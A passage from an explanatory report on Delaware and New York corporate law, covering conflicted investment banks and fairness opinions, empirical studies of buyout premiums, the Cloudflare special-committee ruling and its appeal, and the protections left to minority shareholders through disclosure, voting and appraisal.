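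*Dearborn*, a similar case, also depended partly on the word "may." The proxy statement disclosed that the committee's bank "may have committed" money to the controller's funds, when the bank already had nearly half a billion dollars in the controller's affiliates. The bank objected that this was only 0.1% of its investments, but the court thought shareholders might still want to know.

These decisions predate the 2025 statute, but a buyout by a controlling stockholder still needs an informed vote to qualify for the safe harbor. The parent should therefore expect courts to keep reading the fee disclosures closely. In both cases, the justices treated hiring a conflicted bank and disclosing the conflict as separate questions. A committee may have good reasons to keep the bank that knows the industry best, but it must still give shareholders the figures.

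### Do conflicted banks get worse prices?

Calomiris and Hitscherich derived testable predictions from the critics' suspicion. If contingent fees lead banks to approve low prices, companies that pay more of the fee up front should get higher prices. If banks favour buyers they have worked for, those buyers should pay less.

They tested both predictions on 170 friendly cash takeovers worth over $100 million, announced between 1994 and 2002 and later completed. The average bank earned $4.2 million, or 1.04% of the deal's value, and about 16% of that fee was fixed, so the bank received it whatever happened. The average premium over the share price four weeks earlier was 54.6%. It was 58.9% in the 65 deals with a wholly contingent fee and 50.5% in the 53 deals with the largest fixed share, the opposite of what the critics would expect. Most of that gap disappeared after the researchers corrected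 for the way a higher price reduces the fixed share. Where the bank had worked for the buyer before, the premium was 53.4%, compared with 54.9% in the other deals. Neither difference was statistically significant, and regressions that allowed for the companies' characteristics gave the same result.

Two features of the study's design weaken this result. Calomiris and Hitscherich left out going-private deals, management buyouts and leveraged buyouts, where conflicts are likely to be worst, so their sample includes no deals like the parent's offer. Even in the 53 deals with the largest fixed share, an average of 58% of the fee depended on the deal closing, so they were comparing very contingent fees with fairly contingent ones.

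Premiums also vary too much for 170 deals to settle whether past ties to the buyer affect them. Based on the averages and standard errors the study reports, premiums in deals with such ties are likely somewhere between about 14 percentage points lower and about 11 points higher. On a $10.00 share, 14 points is $1.40, more than the gap between the parent's offer and the middle valuation. The study rules out an enormous effect, but it would not detect one that would matter a great deal to the teacher.

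Makhija and Narayanan (2007), in *Fairness Opinions in Mergers and Acquisitions*, studied share prices and reached a more critical conclusion. Investors in both the buyer and the target marked down deals in which the advising banks also wrote the fairness opinions, though less so when the bank had a good reputation. They interpret this as investors allowing for the banks' conflict of interest, and they found signs that boards buy opinions as legal cover. But they too found no effect from contingent fees, which counts against the critics, who complain about those fees most. Liu notes that they relied mainly on a commercial database that misses many of the opinions targets obtain, so some deals they counted as having no opinion may have had one.

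A third line of work compares the banks' valuations with the deal prices. In a Purdue dissertation, *The information content of fairness opinions in negotiated mergers*, Matthew Cain found that buyers' banks valued the target well above the price their clients were paying, while targets' banks gave valuations that were accurate on average. The buyers' banks were no more optimistic when their fees were contingent or when they had past ties to either side. Cain and David Denis later published the research, which covered more than 500 valuations, according to the news release *Contrary to popular belief, investment banks do add value to M&As* (2012).

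Cain also looked at how share prices moved when shareholders first saw the opinions. If the target's bank had valued the company above the agreed price, the buyer's shares tended to rise at about that time. Investors had evidently learned from the opinions that the buyer was getting a good deal. This is only partly reassuring for the target's shareholders, because their own board's bank had called that price fair.

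Being right on average is also a weaker test than it sounds, because Shaffer's research on discount rates showed that banks tend to move their valuations towards the agreed price. Banks that did this consistently would look accurate to anyone who measured value by that price.

### When the buyer asks for an opinion

The largest apparent effects are on the buyer's side, where boards have more choice about whether to get an opinion. Kisgen, Qian and Song (2009), in *Are fairness opinions fair?*, studied deals from 1994 to 2003, in which 80% of targets and 37% of buyers obtained one. For targets, an opinion made no difference to the outcome. Buyers with an opinion paid lower premiums, and lower still if more than one adviser gave an opinion. Yet buyers with an opinion had a 2.3% lower announcement return (the change in share price when investors hear of the deal), especially if they paid a high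 premium.

A buyer that negotiates a lower price should please its investors, so the two findings seem to contradict each other. One explanation is that boards ask for opinions when they are nervous about a deal. Suppose 100 safe purchases each raise the buyer's share price by 1% and 100 risky ones each lower it by 3%. Boards get opinions for 20 of the safe deals and 80 of the risky ones. The deals with an opinion then lose 2.2% on average, and the deals without one gain 0.2%. The opinions have no effect in this example, but the gap is 2.4 points, about the size that Kisgen and colleagues found.

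Liu tried to get around this problem using 2,768 deals from 1996 to 2011. Of the buyers, 78% hired a financial adviser, and 43% of those obtained an opinion. US stock exchanges require a buyer to hold a shareholder vote if it pays with new shares amounting to 20% or more of its stock, and buyers just above that line were much more likely to get an opinion than buyers just below it. Because companies on either side of the line were otherwise similar, Liu could compare them as if chance had decided who got an opinion. In this comparison the sign of the effect reversed, and opinions were associated with higher announcement returns for the buyer and for the two companies combined.

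Liu's comparison deals with nervous boards better than the earlier studies did. But crossing the 20% line brings a shareholder vote as well as an opinion, and investors may have welcomed the vote rather than the opinion. Some buyers also deliberately keep their share issues under the line, and those buyers may not have the best deals.

A second estimate in the same dissertation is more doubtful. Liu found that obtaining multiple opinions raised target shareholders' returns by 31% from 20 days before the announcement to 20 days after it. On the example company's $10.00 share, that is $3.10, slightly more than the whole premium in the parent's offer. It is hard to believe that one more opinion is worth that much. More likely, the statistical method did not fully separate the effect of a second opinion from other influences on the price. To do so, it has to find something that pushes companies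 towards a second opinion without affecting the price in any other way.

These studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different things (the premium, the investors' reaction, the accuracy of a valuation) on different sides of the deal. Studies of targets also have few companies without an opinion to use as a comparison. Nearly every public company that agrees to a sale gets one, and those that don't are likely to be unusual in other ways.

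### The refusals nobody sees

All of these studies have the same gap in their data. When a bank tells a board that a price is too low, the board usually gets a better price or gives up the deal, and either way the public doesn't see a letter calling the deal unfair. Calomiris and Hitscherich quote a senior merger lawyer who told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2005, "The reason you don't see unfairness opinions is that those deals won't get done." The New York City bar association told regulators the same year that this happened much more often than people realised.

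Suppose 100 boards each ask a bank about an offer, and 30 of the offers are too low. A careful bank would object to 25 of the 30, and those boards would drop the deal. A bank that signs anything would object to none. Shareholders would see 75 favourable letters from the careful bank, 100 from the other, and no unfavourable letters from either. About 7% of the deals that went ahead with the careful bank would be underpriced, against 30% with the other. But to measure that difference, a researcher would have to know which prices were too low, which is the judgment the letters were supposed to provide.

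So although nearly all published opinions are favourable, as critics often point out, that is poor evidence that banks will sign anything. The evidence for the defence is equally poor, because the bankers and lawyers who report frequent refusals have an interest in saying so and publish no count. Studies of completed deals can detect part of a careful bank's effect, because deals that still close after its objections should have better prices. But they miss the deals that a bank's objection stopped, where shareholders kept their shares. When a board replaces a reluctant bank with a willing one, the record includes only the second bank's letter.

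Unfavourable opinions do sometimes become public. Liu reproduces an opinion that an initial price was unfair, along with one that the revised price was fair. In Australia, shareholders receive independent experts' reports even when the verdict is unfavourable. FINRA could produce better evidence cheaply by requiring banks to report how many engagements ended because the bank would not sign a fairness opinion. Its examiners already inspect banks' procedures, but it does not publish their findings on individual banks.

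### Old samples and newer evidence

Much of this evidence comes from deals made under different legal conditions. Kisgen and colleagues, and Calomiris and Hitscherich, studied only deals made before Rule 5150 and before the rulings in *Southern Peru* and *Rural Metro* gave banks reason to fear the Court of Chancery. Liu's data end in 2011, and the deals in Berger and colleagues' November 2025 paper end in 2015, so none of these studies can show whether banks or committees changed their contracts after *Inovalon* and *Foundation Building Materials*.

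Newer research has mostly shifted from whether an opinion changes the price to how banks reach their numbers. Eaton and colleagues collected discount rates from deals up to 2017. The rates were much higher in management buyouts, where the buyers also have influence over the company's bank, but contingent fees made no significant difference. Earlier studies by Makhija and Narayanan, by Calomiris and Hitscherich, and by Cain also did not find an effect from contingent fees.

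Four null results from different methods suggest that the choice of bank may matter more than the form of the fee, but they don't show that contingent fees are harmless. Almost every target's bank has a largely contingent contract, so researchers have few others to compare. Judging by the fee arithmetic, the harm should also be greatest when a committee ought to refuse a deal, and those deals are the least likely to appear in the data.

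For the $13.00 offer, the committee has little to lose by being strict about both the bank's independence and its fee. It can pick a bank that has earned nothing from the parent or its co-investors in the past two years, and bar it from working for them for two years after the vote. It can pay the bank a flat $3 million in two instalments, neither of which depends on its conclusion. The committee's lawyers should negotiate the contract directly with the bank, without showing a draft to the chief executive or the parent.

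## Telling a working committee from a rubber stamp

A committee is a rubber stamp if it would have approved the deal whatever the terms. This can be true even when its members are independent, it has the power to refuse, and its bank is paid a flat fee. From outside, working committees and rubber stamps look much alike, because both produce minutes, a bank's letter and a vote in favour. Vice Chancellor Laster had to tell them apart in *In re Cloudflare*, decided on October 16, 2026, and he had much more evidence than the minutes.

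### Cloudflare's founders and their votes

Matthew Prince and Michelle Zatlyn founded Cloudflare in 2009 and took it public ten years later with two classes of stock. The public's Class A shares have one vote each, and the founders' Class B shares have ten. National Law Review reports that the founders' share of the votes peaked at 60% in 2021 and had dropped to 50.3% by June 2026. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the founders had sold about $1.8 billion of stock since 2020, and the company had diluted their votes by issuing new Class A shares for pay and acquisitions. At that pace they would have lost their majority by December 2026.

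The recapitalization, a change in the company's classes of shares, would have let them keep selling without losing control. Each Class B share would become one Class A share plus one preferred share that carried nine votes and almost no economic value. The company would then split every Class A share into a Class A share and a new nonvoting Class C share.

Before the change, a founder who sold a Class B share worth $100 gave up all ten of its votes. Afterwards she would hold a Class A share worth about $50 with one vote, a Class C share worth about $50 with no votes, and the preferred share with nine votes. She could sell the Class C share for $50 and lose no votes. If she also sold the Class A share, she would have the full $100 and still hold nine of the ten votes.

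Two Cloudflare shareholders sued on June 5, 2026. They claimed that the founders could sell about $3.6 billion of Class C stock without losing voting power, and could cut their stakes to as little as 2% while keeping control, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cloudflare’s Restructuring Draws Legal Challenges From Investors* (2026). The plaintiffs' expert later estimated the founders' direct benefit at more than $4 billion.

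In return, the founders promised that most of the board would be independent, that the independent directors would approve any acquisition using more than $100 million of Class C stock, and that both classes would be treated equally in a merger. These promises have some value, but the founders gave up little by making them compared with $4 billion.

At the annual meeting on June 30, the company asked stockholders to vote on six charter amendments, but not on the preferred stock or the exchange of Class B shares. The amendments passed with 58% to 59% of all votes, but the founders held 50.3%, and only 15.6% to 17.7% of the remaining voting power was in favour. This vote could not bring the deal within the safe harbor, so the defendants had to rely on the committee's approval.

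### The committee's second record

The board had formed the committee in October 2025. One member, Karim Lakhani, a professor at Harvard Business School, had taught both founders in 2007 and had stayed at Prince's home in Lisbon. Another, Scott Sandell, was executive chairman of New Enterprise Associates, a venture firm that had made over $3 billion from a $50 million investment in Cloudflare. He had attended Prince's wedding and spent a Thanksgiving with Prince and his in-laws. The plaintiffs did not challenge the independence of the third member, Katrin Suder. Laster applied the statutory presumption and let stand the board's view that all three were disinterested.

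The committee hired an experienced Delaware law firm and the investment bank Centerview. It met eighteen times in six months and produced hundreds of pages of detailed minutes and presentations. If the court had seen only those documents, it would probably have found a model process. But the plaintiffs were seeking a preliminary injunction to halt the deal until trial, and they obtained documents and questioned witnesses before the hearing. The record grew to include more than 160 exhibits and testimony from eight witnesses to the events.

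Centerview's notes mentioned a "[n]eed to figure out the narrative" and to ensure "gets" for the founders. Prince said he "loved" one structure, and from then on the committee pursued only that one, though Legal 500 reports that Centerview had identified alternatives. Dropping options after comparing them is normal for a committee, but here the founder's preference seems to have settled the choice.

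The committee also gathered evidence for only one side. One member used an AI chatbot to research founder control and asked only about the benefits. The chatbot could also have listed the drawbacks, which the public shareholders needed someone to examine. The committee then hired a professor named Sonnenfeld as its expert, knowing that he favoured dual-class structures, in which founders hold shares with extra votes.

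At a dinner in Lisbon, a committee member told Prince, without authorization, that the committee would come to accept the founders' position. When its next proposal fell short of that, Prince sent many angry texts late at night, called the member a "liar" and threatened to resign. Two directors who were not on the committee then became involved in its work. The last disputed term was how much capital the founders had to keep at risk, and the parties settled on 40%, the figure Prince had said he expected.

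Committee members, founders and allied directors had meanwhile been using Signal, a messaging app, with settings that deleted messages automatically, in some chats after one day. Although lawyers had warned them that a lawsuit was likely, nobody turned off the deletion until June 5, 2026, when they received a formal instruction to preserve evidence. The defence witnesses denied discussing anything of substance on Signal, but some surviving messages contradicted them. One chat was also called "CF Special Committee", and another had a picture of a bus for a title, which Laster took to mean that everyone needed to get on board with the founders' wishes.

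### Why the paperwork did not show good faith

The 2025 statute requires a committee to act in good faith but does not define the term, so Laster applied the existing case law. Legal 500 explains that a director acts in good faith only if she actually believes that her decision serves the corporation and its stockholders. Her reason for pursuing any other aim is irrelevant, so a member who gives in because she is tired of arguing fails the test just as one who takes a bribe does.

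A judge has to infer belief from conduct. Minutes are weak evidence of belief because lawyers help write them, knowing that a court may read them. Cloudflare's committee had discussed what would make "a good fact pattern" for litigation.

Imagine 100 committees, of which 80 weigh the deal honestly and 20 would approve anything. Suppose that 76 of the honest committees and 18 of the rubber stamps keep full minutes. A reader who sees full minutes can then lower her estimate that the committee is a rubber stamp from 20% to only 19%. Now suppose that 4 of the honest committees and 8 of the rubber stamps research only the arguments in favour. When she sees that behaviour, her estimate should rise to two in three. (The numbers are invented. The comparison depends on how much more often one kind of committee behaves this way than the other.)

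Deleted Signal messages hurt the defendants in a similar way. Even members of careful committees sometimes send careless messages, but these members had reason to expect a lawsuit, and they could no longer use the missing messages in their defense. Delaware judges had already dealt with this problem in the litigation over the sale of the wrestling company WWE. Richards Layton's *From Signal to ChatGPT* (2026) describes how the court faulted Vince McMahon and others for losing Signal messages. The court held that circulating a notice to preserve evidence was not enough, and that each person had to turn off automatic deletion.

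*Cloudflare Investors Seek Block On Founder Control Plan* (Rutz, 2026) reports Cloudflare's defence that the plan was a fair effort to keep its longtime leaders engaged. A committee might sincerely conclude that public shareholders would lose more if Prince left than if he kept control, and it would be acting in good faith if it gave him what he wanted for that reason. His threat to resign fits this account as well as it fits the plaintiffs'. But one would expect members worried about losing him to ask what his departure would cost and whether something cheaper, such as a new stock award, would keep him. The evidence that the outcome was fixed first and the arguments gathered afterwards counts against the committee.

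Laster compared the case to the "controlled mindset" of *Southern Peru*, but he made no final finding. At this stage, the plaintiffs only had to show a reasonable probability of success, and the defendants may still win at trial.

### What the defendants won

The plaintiffs lost every argument about how to read the statute. They had pointed to Section 144(d)(6), which preserves the courts' power to issue orders against devices meant to "deter, delay, or preclude a change of control". They argued that the founders were about to lose their majority, so a plan to prevent that was such a device. Laster thought the text could be read either way. He decided that it covers traditional takeover defences and interference with elections, but not a company's own deals with its controlling stockholder. Otherwise shareholders could avoid the safe harbor whenever a deal touched on control and they sued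 before it closed.

Laster also limited attacks on the board's choice of committee members. The plaintiffs said that the board had overlooked some of the members' ties to the founders. He held that such an oversight matters only if the board was grossly negligent. Even then, the defendants would lose the heightened presumption that the directors were disinterested, but could still use the safe harbor. Reviewing the board's choice for entire fairness would have made the safe harbor depend on the test it was designed to replace.

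The presumption, with its demanding standard of proof, does not extend to good faith. Plaintiffs' lawyers therefore now have their best chance of defeating the safe harbor by arguing that a deal was not approved "in good faith and without gross negligence."

A month earlier, the Court of Chancery had applied the other half of that requirement in *Dodiya v. Franklin*. A conflicted director leaked confidential data to the buyer during the sale of a company. According to Goodwin's *When the Safe Harbor Is Not Safe* (2026), the board learned of the leak and then restored his access to information about the sale. The judge thought it reasonably conceivable that the board had been grossly negligent, so the safe harbor was unavailable at that stage. The court still dismissed most of the directors from the suit, because they were disinterested and the plaintiff had not alleged that they acted in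 bad faith.

A bad deal is also not enough to show bad faith. Block, the payments company led by Jack Dorsey, bought the music service TIDAL from owners including the rapper Jay-Z. A committee approved the $306 million price after learning that TIDAL was failing, was losing major contracts and faced a criminal investigation. It also knew that Dorsey was the only person in Block's management who favoured the purchase. The Delaware Court of Chancery wrote that this "seemed, by all accounts, a terrible business decision", but that independent directors are free to make one if they act in good faith.

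The law also does not forbid a committee to extend a founder's control. The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, had a charter that would have converted its ten-vote shares into ordinary ones when they became too small a part of the total. A committee agreed to delay that conversion, stockholders sued, and the court dismissed the suit, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Stockholder Litigation Update*. The Trade Desk had followed the double approval of *MFW*, so a majority of its minority holders had also voted in favour, whereas most of Cloudflare's had not.

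### The appeal

On November 3, 2026, the Court of Chancery certified an appeal in *Cloudflare*, endorsing a request for the Delaware Supreme Court to rule before trial. According to Mayer Brown's *Cloudflare* (2026), one of the two questions is whether the "*Disney* standard" still governs good faith under the amended statute. That standard comes from litigation in the 2000s over a Disney executive's severance pay, in which the courts held that directors act in bad faith if they intentionally pursue a purpose other than the company's best interests. If the justices replace it with a narrower test, such as proof of a dishonest motive, a committee that merely gave in to a founder could pass that test.

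The second question is whether a court should judge the good faith of the committee as a whole or of each director. Two votes on a committee of three are enough for the safe harbor, so if the court judges each director separately, the plaintiffs will probably have to show that two members lacked good faith. One member's promise over dinner would then matter much less, unless another member knew of it and went along.

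The Supreme Court can choose whether to take such an appeal, and on November 24 Mayer Brown described that decision as still pending. The answer could also affect Meta, which plans to create nonvoting shares. *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* (Rutz, 2026) reports that the Court of Chancery will hold a hearing in that dispute in January. Laster recounts that Meta, then called Facebook, previously proposed issuing two nonvoting shares for each existing share, which would have moved two-thirds of its economic value into nonvoting stock, and agreed to drop the plan after stockholders sued.

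The sharpest public criticism of the *Cloudflare* ruling is that directors can no longer protect themselves. Tian (2026) argues in *Corporate boards’ loss of faith in Delaware’s elusive new 'good faith' contrivance* that no checklist or process can now secure good faith. In *Cloudflare’s appeal won’t fix what’s broken in Delaware’s Chancery Court*, Tian (2026) warns boards not to take comfort from the appeal. The second article's co-author, Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, is apparently the same professor the committee hired as its expert.

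The critics are right that procedure alone cannot meet a test of belief, and this reduces the certainty that the 2025 statute was supposed to provide. But another committee can avoid nearly everything that hurt Cloudflare's. It can compare several structures, ask about costs as well as benefits, stop its members from making private promises to the founder, and keep its messages. These steps cannot guarantee a win in court, but they make it harder for members to drift into approving whatever the founder wants.

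### Seventeen meetings at Avangrid

A New York case had the opposite result on a record that looked much the same. Iberdrola, a Spanish energy company, owned about 81.6% of the utility Avangrid and offered $34.25 a share for the rest in early 2024. A 2015 agreement already required approval by an independent committee and a vote of the minority shareholders. Mondaq reports that the committee met seventeen times. It contacted eight financial firms, interviewed four, considered each firm's independence and possible conflicts, and hired Moelis. It accepted $35.75 a share plus continued regular dividends, and the deal closed in December 2024.

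Public shareholders sued, alleging that committee members had political ties to Iberdrola's chief executive and had praised him publicly, that one was his friend, and that the committee's mandate required it to consider Iberdrola's interests. The trial court applied the *MFW* conditions, which New York follows for buyouts, and dismissed the complaint. An appeals court unanimously affirmed in 2026. The plaintiffs have asked the state's highest court to hear the case, mainly over the disputed minority vote, but that court grants only about 5% of such requests. A commentator on Mondaq thinks the odds are poor, though he seems unsure that the committee was truly independent.

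The price rose by $1.50, or 4.4%. In the example, the same percentage would raise the parent's offer from $13.00 to $13.57, giving the public holders about $23 million more and the teacher with 400 shares $228 more. Such an increase shows that the opening offer was not the parent's limit, but it does not show how hard the committee bargained.

The parent's private limit might have been $13.60, in which case the committee got almost everything available. If the limit was $16.00, the committee got 57 cents out of a possible $3.00. Or the parent might have planned to pay $13.57 from the start and opened lower so that the committee would have something to win. The public sees the same opening and final prices in all three cases. At Avangrid, some of the credit for the higher price may also belong to the Qatar Investment Authority, a large shareholder that publicly called Iberdrola's first offer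 too low.

*Southern Peru* shows how misleading such movement can be. Grupo México cut the number of shares it asked for by about 7%, but the share price had risen so much that it still got more in dollars than it had first requested.

The two courts also saw different evidence. The Avangrid court dismissed the case on the written complaint, without examining private messages or questioning the committee members. Judged only on a complaint, Cloudflare's committee would have looked about as good, since it met one more time and had its own respected bank and law firm. The Avangrid committee may well have been sincere, but the dismissal means only that the plaintiffs could not allege enough to suggest otherwise.

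### Whether committees raise the price

A single case cannot show whether committees get minority holders more money, so researchers have used changes in Delaware law to compare groups of buyouts by controlling stockholders. After the 2001 *Siliconix* decision, a controller that negotiated a merger still faced fairness review in court, but one that made a tender offer directly to the public holders could avoid it. In a 2007 study, Guhan Subramanian found that minority holders received less on average in the tender offers than in the mergers.

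That result suggests that bargaining through a committee, backed by court review, has some value. But it doesn't separate the committee's effect from the court's. Controllers also chose which route to take, and a parent that expected a strong committee would have had more reason to go straight to the shareholders, so the companies in the two groups may have differed from the start.

Fernán Restrepo later compared buyouts before and after *MFW*. Controllers used the double approval much more often once it earned them review under the business judgment rule, but he found no clear change in what the minority received. The minority vote may add nothing to what a committee already gets, or two effects may have cancelled out. If the vote raised premiums by 3 percentage points and the weaker threat of a lawsuit lowered them by 3, a researcher would find no change in premiums, although each effect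 would be worth 30 cents on a $10.00 share.

The effect of committees on premiums is also hard to detect. Controllers make few buyouts in any one year, and premiums vary so much that even Calomiris and Hitscherich's sample of 170 takeovers left a wide margin of error. An average also combines committees that bargain and committees that don't. And some of a committee's best work may be refusing a deal, which, like a bank's refusal to give a fairness opinion, never appears in the data.

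The two findings fit the view that a committee helps most when the controller has something to fear if the committee process goes wrong. But they are too indirect for a shareholder to judge from them whether a particular committee is any good.

### Signs an outsider can check

To judge a particular committee, a shareholder can start with the company's proxy statement, which usually describes how the parties negotiated. One warning sign proves little, but several together should make her suspicious.

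1. The committee could not refuse. The mandates at Footprint and Southern Peru both lacked an express veto. The wording of the mandate matters, and so does its date, since a power granted late in the talks will have done little for the bargaining.

2. The committee looked at a single option, and it was the controller's favourite. This happened at Cloudflare. Footprint's committee and board left two rival proposals unpursued. Shareholders outside the funds' group then had three weeks to decide whether to join the financing, and could do only limited checks after committing themselves, according to National Law Review's *Guilbeau v. Footprint Int’l Holdco, Inc*.

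3. The committee gave up its protections and got little for them. Southern Peru's committee did this in its last weeks of bargaining. A reader should add up all the terms, in dollars, at the date of the agreement. If the controller ever named a figure that it expected to reach, that is a better baseline than its opening offer.

4. The experts had already made up their minds. Anyone can look up what a professor has published on founder control. Avangrid's committee interviewed four firms and asked about conflicts, which is modest evidence in its favour. At Foundation Building Materials, the controller's directors commented on the pay of the committee's own bank.

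5. Bad news changed nothing. Southern Peru's committee did not ask for a new valuation when the company's earnings beat the forecast. The board in *Dodiya* found a leak and then gave the leaker his access back.

6. Shareholders without a stake voted no. At Cloudflare, more than four-fifths of the independent voting power did not support the amendments, and both major proxy advisers, Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis, had recommended against them. This is the cheapest sign to check, though it arrives after the committee has finished. A controller's total can hide it, so a reader has to subtract the controller's own votes first.

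7. Members talked to the controller in private, or their messages disappeared. The dinner in Lisbon and the chats on Signal were probably the most telling evidence at Cloudflare, and no proxy statement would have mentioned them. Shareholders usually learn of such things only if they sue and the court lets them see documents. A company could help by stating in its proxy statement that committee members kept all their messages and reported every contact with the controller, since a false statement there would itself be grounds for a lawsuit.

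## What is left to the shareholders: disclosure, the vote and appraisal in court

If the committee recommends the $13.00 buyout and its bank signs the letter, the public holders have three protections left. The company must tell them the important facts before they vote, they can vote the deal down, and any holder who thinks the price is too low can refuse the cash and have a court value the shares in an appraisal.

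### What the proxy statement must say

A Delaware company must disclose a fact if a reasonable shareholder would probably want to weigh it before voting. A plaintiff need not show that the fact would have changed anyone's vote. One false or missing fact of this kind is enough to deprive the vote of its legal effect, which is why the missing bank fees at Inovalon mattered.

A company that raises a subject must also avoid telling only half of it. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Bill Le Clair v. KnowBe4, Inc* (2026), Chancellor McCormick repeated an earlier court's warning that "proxy statements are not intended to be mysteries to be solved by their audience". But she held that shareholders are not entitled to a play-by-play account of the board's work. Directors can usually leave out approaches from potential buyers who never made an offer worth pursuing.

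### A false sentence at Whole Earth

The *Dodiya* case, in which a board let a leaker back into its meetings, also depended on what shareholders read before they voted. In *Seetal Dodiya v. Michael E. Franklin*, Vice Chancellor Will (2026) took the facts from the complaint, so they have not been proved. Ten days after becoming interim chief executive of Whole Earth Brands, a sweetener maker, Michael Franklin secretly sent his father's investment firm a 54-page valuation of the company. It valued the shares at $9.73 each when they were trading at $3.84. Sababa, a company his father controlled, then bought millions of shares at $2.67 to $3.10 and in June 2023 offered $4.00 a share for the rest.

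The board asked Franklin to promise in writing not to pass on anything more, and he refused. He resigned as chief executive in October but stayed on the board. Within weeks the company sent him papers on the special committee's work and let him sit in on its report about his father's bid. The committee settled at $4.875 a share, 56% above the share price before the bid. The midpoint of its bank's valuation range was $7.80, based on forecasts that managers had lowered twice during the talks.

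The proxy statement disclosed that Franklin had leaked information, but not what it was. It also stated that after he stepped aside he had received nothing from the company about the sale. More than 26 million unaffiliated shares voted for the merger and only about 180,000 shares voted against.

On August 26, 2026, Will held that a reasonable shareholder would plausibly want to know that the buyer's son kept getting updates after the board had discovered his leak. The defendants lost the safe harbor for an informed vote because of that omission alone, so she did not need to examine the other alleged omissions. They had already lost the safe harbor for approval by directors because of the board's apparent gross negligence. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Significant Ruling on Amended Section 144* (2026), no earlier decision had analysed whether a deal qualified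 for the new safe harbors.

The shareholders won less than this suggests. The company's charter protected directors from damages for carelessness, so the only remaining defendants are Franklin and the executive chairman, who had privately negotiated a $1.4 million consulting contract with the buyer. The father and his companies are out of the case because the claims against them relied on a different statute, which does not require an informed vote.

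A careful reader of the proxy statement could not have spotted the false sentence. Seetal Dodiya, the shareholder who sued, asked for the company's internal documents two weeks before the vote, but she had to go to trial to get them, and the court ordered the company to hand them over six months after the vote. Disclosure rules therefore protect shareholders mainly by making directors fear a later lawsuit, and in a case like this one most directors have little to fear personally.

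### What an informed vote does

In *Corwin v. KKR Financial Holdings* (2015), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the business judgment rule applies if disinterested stockholders approve a merger with full information and without coercion. A judge will then usually dismiss the suit. *Corwin* does not cover a controlling stockholder with a conflict, so it would not help the parent in the example. It matters most when the buyer is an outsider but some of the directors have conflicts.

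KnowBe4, a cybersecurity training company, was in that position when the private equity firm Vista bought it in 2023 for $4.6 billion. The investment firms KKR and Elephant Partners and the founder, who was also chief executive, together held 68% of the votes. They agreed to exchange about $682 million of their shares for stakes in the company under its new owner. A holder who does this wants a high price for the shares it sells but benefits from a low price on everyone else's.

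The plaintiffs said that the three were a controlling group, but McCormick found that they had acted in parallel, with no agreement to work together. She assumed that a majority of the board had conflicts, which would normally bring entire fairness review, but held that the stockholders' vote removed the need for it. Halper, Holmes and colleagues, in *Delaware Chancery Dismisses KnowBe4 Take-Private Challenge*, report that 99.0% of the minority shares voted in favour. They also credit the committee's handling of the sale. Its bank contacted 16 other possible buyers, though none bid, and the committee kept KKR and Elephant out of its negotiations. The price rose from $24.00 to $24.90.

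McCormick's hardest question concerned the committee's bank, Morgan Stanley, which held about $200 million of KKR's stock and $350 million in companies KKR had invested in. The committee knew this, but the shareholders did not. In *Dearborn*, the Supreme Court thought shareholders might care about a similar undisclosed sum. McCormick distinguished that case because KKR was neither the controller nor the buyer and had not negotiated with the committee. That answers the worry that the bank favored the other side in the negotiations. It is less convincing about the bank's own interest, because KKR was going to own part of the company after the deal.

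The votes at Whole Earth and KnowBe4 were almost equally lopsided, but only one counted. This makes sense because a 99% vote shows that shareholders prefer the deal to what they expect without it, and those expectations come largely from the proxy statement. In the example, a pension fund that believes its shares are worth $14.29 would still vote for $13.00 if it expected them to fall back to $10.00 without the buyout.

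### Who counts as a minority holder

KnowBe4's minority shareholders included Kevin Mitnick, a former director whom the founder called a dear friend. He held 31% of the unaffiliated votes and had signed an agreement to vote for the merger. If every unaffiliated holder had voted, the deal would have needed only about 28% of the other unaffiliated votes. The Delaware Court of Chancery saw no problem, because Mitnick received the same price as everyone else and the proxy statement disclosed his agreement. The vote was 99.0% in favour, so his votes did not decide the result.

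When Iberdrola bought out the utility Avangrid in 2024, the Qatar Investment Authority owned 3.7% of Avangrid and was Iberdrola's largest shareholder, with 8.7%. According to the complaint, Iberdrola insisted that the Qatari fund be allowed to vote with the minority. The trial judge, Borrok (2025), accepted this in *Matter of Avangrid, Inc. Shareholder Litig. v XXX*, partly because the plaintiffs conceded that the merger would still have passed without the fund's votes, by a very narrow margin.

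Whether it would have passed depends on which shares are counted in the total. Minority holders cast 40.2 million votes in favour, including the fund's 14.4 million, and 4.0 million against. Holders of another 14.6 million shares abstained, and brokers held 4.9 million for customers who had given no voting instructions. Iberdrola's stake implies that the minority held about 71 million shares, including those not represented at the meeting.

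| Votes in favour, as a share of | With the Qatari fund | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Minority votes cast for or against | 91% | 86% |
| Minority shares represented at the meeting | 63% | 52% |
| All minority shares | 56% | 45% |

The plaintiffs' razor-thin margin matches the middle row. But Avangrid's agreement with Iberdrola required a majority of all the voting power held by other shareholders, which is the last row. By that measure, the merger seems to fall short without the fund, despite the plaintiffs' concession. Delaware's statute uses the first row, where the fund makes almost no difference.

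The fund had more reason to want a higher price than the plaintiffs implied. Each extra dollar a share would have cost Iberdrola about $71 million, and the fund would have borne 8.7% of that, or $6.2 million. It would have gained $14.4 million on its own Avangrid shares, for a net gain of $8.2 million. That is a little over half as much per share as an ordinary holder would have gained, and it fits the fund's objection to the first offer. The calculation leaves out any other business between the fund and Iberdrola, whose relationship the complaint describes as a long partnership.

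Investors also sued in federal court, claiming that the voting materials concealed a committee member's ties to Iberdrola. Bloomberg Law's *Avangrid Beats Investors’ Suit Over Conflict in Iberdrola Buyout* (2025) reports that the judge dismissed that case too, because the investors had not shown the relationship was significant.

### Asking a court to set the price

A shareholder who loses the vote can still ask for appraisal. In Delaware, she must demand it before the vote and must not vote for the merger. If the court decides that her shares were worth more than the $13.00 deal price, she collects the difference, but holders who accepted that price receive nothing more.

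If a court valued the example company at $14.29 a share, the teacher would gain a little over $500 and the pension fund with 2 million shares about $2.6 million. If a trial with valuation experts cost $3 million, even the fund would lose money unless the court also awarded it costs. Specialist investors therefore bring many of these cases. Seymour, Phillips and Lockwood (2026), in *Corporate M and A 2026*, say that in the Cayman Islands most of these investors bought shares specifically to dissent.

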